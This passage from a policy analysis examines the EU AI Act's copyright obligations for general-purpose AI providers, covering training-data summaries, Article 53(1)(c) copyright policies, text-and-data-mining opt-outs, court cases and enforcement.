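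The first argument justifies rejecting a list of every book and photograph, but not limiting the domain list to the top 10%, since a complete list of domains would still not identify any works. The Commission has to rely on trade secrets for that limit, and it does not show why the remaining 90% of domains are more sensitive than the largest sites. The argument about licensed data also does not account for authors whose publishers or collecting societies signed the licence, and who may not know which company has their work.

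The timing also drew criticism. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before August 2025. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that companies might prolong the delay by presenting new versions of those models as mere updates.

### How providers have complied

Few companies published summaries in the first months. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. By January 2026 they had found four from smaller developers. They also assessed a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but was not presented as the required summary.

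They scored each document on up to 242 points, leaving out any that did not apply and giving more weight to important information. "Transparency" measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" measures whether people can easily access and understand it. One evaluator scored the documents and a second checked the scores.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
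|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

These scores mostly reflect how well a developer filled in the form. Bria AI trained its model only on licensed data, and the template requires almost no information about such data, so the company could score 94.7% for usefulness while telling rightsholders very little. Microsoft's low score is easier to interpret because the company left out whole sections and answered a question about the use of public data by stating that it follows the law on personal information.

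In March 2026, a Tech Policy Press article on how large developers were avoiding the duty still listed OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies with no summary. Many more summaries had appeared by 2 August, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Five days later, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, reported average grades of mostly C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. It found no provider that had named the specific websites it crawled. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl but not which version, and each version contains different pages. A novelist therefore could not use the summaries to trace her book's website in either the providers' own crawls or Common Crawl.

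The AI Accountability Lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, and it lists 46 more models that appear to need one. Small and open developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative have the best grades. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a C and a D+. In August the group had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek are now on the list too. The AI Office is investigating whether providers' summaries comply with the Act.

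## The duty to have a copyright policy: from the Presidency's proposal to Article 53(1)(c)

Parliament's June text covered what developers disclosed about copyrighted data but not how they collected it. The Spanish Presidency proposed a duty on collection in its October Council of the EU note. Under the proposal, providers of foundation models should "demonstrate that they have taken adequate measures" to train in line with EU copyright law, and in particular to respect opt-outs. They should also publish information about their copyright policies.

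This came closer than Parliament's text to what German authors and performers had demanded in April, because a provider would have had to show what it had done about opt-outs. COMMUNIA welcomed the idea and wanted disclosure to focus on copyright policies instead of the content of the training data. If developers named the opt-out methods they obeyed, creators would know which ones to use.

The clause of 28 November was weaker because providers no longer had to demonstrate anything under it or publish their policy. It required them to "put in place a policy to respect Union copyright law", and in particular to identify and respect opt-outs, "including through state of the art technologies where applicable". The Council of the European Union's cover note to the draft still mentioned publishing copyright policies, so the drafters may have dropped publication late or by accident. COMMUNIA did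 not object, and in its December response to the deal it welcomed the obligation it had suggested, although the clause did not require anyone to publish a list of opt-out methods.

| Text | What the provider must do | Must it publish the policy? | Open-source models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency, 17 October 2023 | Demonstrate "adequate measures" to comply with copyright law and respect opt-outs | Information about it | No exemption proposed |
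| Presidency, 28 November | Have a policy to "respect" copyright law and opt-outs | No, despite the cover note | Question put to member states |
| Compromise draft, 6 December | Same | No | Undecided |
| Final Act, 2024 | Have a policy to "comply with" copyright law and opt-outs | No | Duty applies |

### The final wording

Article 53(1)(c) requires "a policy to comply with Union law on copyright and related rights". "Comply with" is a little stricter than "respect", which could mean merely taking an opt-out into account, but the clause requires only a policy. In *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, Quintais (2025) finds it unclear whether a provider must comply fully, make reasonable efforts or simply have a policy on paper, though he thinks the wording points to some actual compliance.

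Two smaller edits may matter more. The final text adds "related rights", which brings in performers, record labels and press publishers, whom the December draft had mentioned only in a recital. It also drops "where applicable" after "state-of-the-art technologies", which makes using those technologies look less optional.

The Act does not define "state-of-the-art technologies", and the phrase does not appear in the Copyright Directive. Quintais takes it as a sign that technical standards for opt-outs may be necessary. The phrase also implies that the duty grows as software improves. For example, a language model can identify an opt-out written in a website's terms and conditions, whereas a simple crawler can only follow robots.txt.

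The Hamburg courts considered whether such a sentence is machine-readable when the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION over a picture it had copied for its dataset. In 2024 the Regional Court leaned towards accepting ordinary language if current software can understand it, and cited the AI Act's phrase. In December 2025 the appeal court found that the sentence was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made the copy. Quintais doubts that terms and conditions are enough for online content even now, although a recital of the Copyright Directive gives them as an example of machine-readable means.

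### Whether Article 4 covers generative AI training

The clause makes most sense if the Copyright Directive's general mining exception covers the training of generative models. If it does not, developers need a licence for protected works whether or not the rightsholder has opted out. In October the Presidency took it as settled that the exception applies, writing that the directive "already foresees" opt-outs from the training of foundation models.

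Some rightsholders disagreed, arguing that lawmakers did not have this kind of use in mind when they adopted the exception in 2019. Paul Keller replied on the Kluwer Copyright Blog that the reference to Article 4(3) should end the dispute because, even if the lawmakers of 2019 had not thought of generative AI, those adopting the AI Act clearly accepted that Article 4 applied to it.

Keller's reply is a good answer on what lawmakers intended, but it does not settle the law, because the AI Act did not amend the Copyright Directive and the Court of Justice decides what the directive means. The recital that accompanied the clause also leaves room to argue that some copies made during training are not mining, since it states only that developers "may" use mining techniques extensively. Quintais reports that some scholars count every copy made in training as mining, some exclude certain copies,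 and some think generative training falls outside the definition.

The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) leaves the interpretation of Article 4 to the Court of Justice. Two German cases and one Hungarian case have tested it so far:

- **Kneschke v LAION.** The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the research exception. The appeal court upheld the result and found that the general exception covered the copying too. The case was about building a dataset, so neither court had to decide whether training a model on it is lawful.
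- **GEMA v OpenAI.** GEMA, the German music collecting society, sued over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court accepted that the exception can cover copying done to prepare training data. It does not cover lyrics that a model has memorised, because keeping them in the model goes beyond analysing them.
- **Like Company v Google.** Advocate General Szpunar advised in November 2026 that the exception generally permits the use of protected works to train language models, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

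In the Hungarian case, the publisher argues that training falls outside the exception because it causes economic harm and is not scientific research, according to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright*. The research argument is weak because Article 4 is open to commercial miners, but economic harm is a more serious objection. Under the three-step test, a general rule of copyright law, an exception must be limited to special cases, must not conflict with normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the rightsholder. Szpunar concludes that the test does not call for a narrower reading of Article 4, but he warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

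Cornelißen notes that the Court often follows its advocates general. If it does here, Keller will have been largely right about training, though the Munich ruling suggests that developers may still be liable for works their models memorise.

### Training outside the EU

The 6 December draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, included a recital that became Recital 106 of the Act. Under it, any provider placing a model on the EU market should have a copyright policy "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training took place. For example, Japan allows copying for AI training on easier terms than the EU, but a company that copies European newspapers and trains a model there should still have a policy if it offers the model in France. The stated aim is a level playing field, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU by applying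 lower copyright standards.

Without such a rule, the duty would fall mainly on companies that train in Europe, and few leading models come from there. *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025), published by the think tank Bruegel, argues that the EU's copyright rules for AI can only last if the EU can keep out models trained under looser ones. Bruegel sees this as a reason to relax the rules, because it expects developers would not retrain their models for Europe.

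The legal objection is that copyright is territorial, so French law, for example, does not normally govern copying on a server in Tokyo. Within days of the deal, COMMUNIA wrote that it was unclear how the EU could apply its copyright law to training abroad without an international agreement. Keller thought the recital was necessary but doubted that it would be legally feasible or effective.

Quintais made the fullest case against extending the duty to copying outside the EU in a 2025 policy brief for the Lisbon Council, which received support from Meta and Google for the project. He argues that the law of the place where copying happens decides whether it was lawful. Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which does not apply to copying in Japan, for example. In his view, only the recital extends the duty to such copying, and recitals cannot create duties.

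He considers three replies:

- The Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are, so the recital only spells out a condition of market entry. Quintais answers that a recital still cannot change the substance of copyright law.
- The duty could apply when a provider scrapes websites from servers in the EU. But websites often store copies of their pages on servers around the world, so nobody can easily tell where the scraping took place.
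- The copying is an essential step towards a product that the company sells in the EU. Quintais replies that the law treats copying a work and selling a finished model as separate acts.

The objection is strong with respect to copyright infringement. A French newspaper probably could not use Article 4 to sue over copies made in Japan. According to TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*, Google made a similar argument in the Like Company hearing. Google accepted that Hungarian law applied to the claim but said it could not reach training done elsewhere.

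But the objection is less convincing against the AI Act's own duty. Article 53(1)(c) itself requires providers to identify and comply with opt-outs "expressed pursuant to Article 4(3)". A French newspaper that puts an opt-out on its website arguably expresses it under Article 4(3) wherever the crawler is. On this reading, Recital 106 explains a duty that Article 53(1)(c) already contains. On the opposite reading, an opt-out has no legal effect where Article 4 does not apply, so the provider has nothing to comply with.

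Quintais accepts that ignoring Recital 106 could lead to penalties under the AI Act, but thinks it would be unreasonable to penalise a provider that had followed the copyright law applicable to its training. Successive drafts of the code of practice also became more cautious. Early ones mentioned the recital or suggested that signatories would voluntarily apply EU standards abroad, but the third left it out.

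### Which duties open-source developers kept

On 28 November the Presidency asked member states whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models that posed no systemic risk. The 6 December draft contained one, but only for developers who also published the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use. They would still have had to publish the training-content summary. The reference to the copyright policy was in square brackets, which usually means that negotiators have not agreed on the text.

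Article 53(2) of the final Act exempts qualifying open-source developers from writing technical documentation for the authorities and from giving information to companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. According to Recital 104, this is because releasing a model openly does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. A model's published parameters do not show, for example, whether the developer obeyed a website's robots.txt.

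The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. Their developers must meet all the duties even if the model is open.

### The copyright chapter of the code of practice

The code of practice of July 2025 turns the one-sentence duty into specific commitments. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs the copyright chapter agrees to

- write a copyright policy, keep it up to date and make someone responsible for it;
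- avoid circumventing paywalls and similar barriers when it crawls the web, and exclude known large-scale piracy sites;
- follow robots.txt and other recognised opt-out signals;
- reduce the risk that its models produce infringing output;
- give rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain.

The code encourages but does not require signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy. Part of the Presidency's October idea remains in the template for the training-content summary, where providers report what they did to respect opt-outs.

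The commitments on crawling apply to crawlers that a company runs itself or has others run for it, but not to ready-made datasets that it downloads. Quintais points out that the organisation that compiled such a dataset has no copyright duties under the AI Act unless it also provides a model. Copyright law still applies to both parties, but this leaves a gap in an area that authors and performers had complained about in April 2023.

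The commitment on output arguably goes beyond the Act. Quintais finds it unclear whether Article 53(1)(c) requires companies to filter what their models generate. Publishers fear that opting out of AI training will make them harder to find, so under the code a signatory that runs a search engine should not let an opt-out harm a site's place in its results. Bruegel objects that this gives AI answer services less information than people using a search engine can see.

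By September 2025 most major developers had signed the code. Bruegel names Meta and xAI as the exceptions and thinks vague wording reassured the others. Companies that do not sign must still comply with Article 53, and the AI Office supervises them too.

### The search for recognised opt-out methods

Robots.txt is the only method the code names. An illustrator whose pictures appear on other people's sites needs an opt-out attached to the picture itself, for example in the file's metadata. Several systems offer this or something similar. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* lists TDMRep and TDM·AI, designed specifically for Article 4(3), and the broader C2PA and IPTC PLUS. Each has its own vocabulary, so a developer that wants to honour every opt-out would have to check for all of them.

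Signatories also commit to following methods that standards bodies adopt or that the EU identifies together with the parties concerned. To identify these methods, the European Commission ran a consultation until 23 January 2026. According to CMS's *AI Training vs Copyright* (2026), the Commission plans to publish a list of generally agreed methods and update it at least every two years. The Commission was still working towards agreement in July.

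Developers have reason to resist a long list of opt-out methods, because each one costs money to support. Writing for a technology industry project, Wham (2026) warned in *Copyright & AI* that mandating ineffective opt-out methods would make AI development harder and more expensive, and argued for international standards instead. The objection is partly right, because a method that few crawlers can detect will protect few works. But waiting for an international standard also benefits companies that don't want to follow more opt-outs in the meantime.

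The Commission has also studied a central registry of opt-outs. A rightsholder would register a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the content of a picture or song, and developers could compare their training files with it. Pinsent Masons reports that the study found such technology, which can recognise content even after someone has reformatted or renamed it, could make opt-outs more effective. This would help the illustrator more than robots.txt does. The Commission describes the registry as an additional method, partly because the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, bars countries from making copyright depend on formalities such as registration.

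### Enforcement and rightsholders' own claims

The duty has the same timetable as the training-content summary, so the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Office, which is part of the Commission, can demand information, and the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market.

The Commission can also fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Parliament's June 2023 text set lower maximums. When setting the fine, the Commission takes into account any commitments the provider made under the code.

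None of this money goes to rightsholders. Quintais notes that they cannot sue under the Act and can only complain to the AI Office. But Article 89 gives an explicit right to complain about a model provider only to companies that build on its model, so a novelist's complaint serves mainly as a tip to the Office.

To get compensation, the novelist has to sue for copyright infringement in a national court. Proving that the provider broke the AI Act would not be enough, because a bad copyright policy is not itself an infringement, but such proof could help her case. Quintais suggests that if the provider ignored an opt-out method that the code recognises, a court might find that it had disregarded a valid opt-out under Article 4(3). The mining exception would then no longer cover her book. She would still have to show that the provider had copied the book, and that EU copyright law applied where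 the copying took place.
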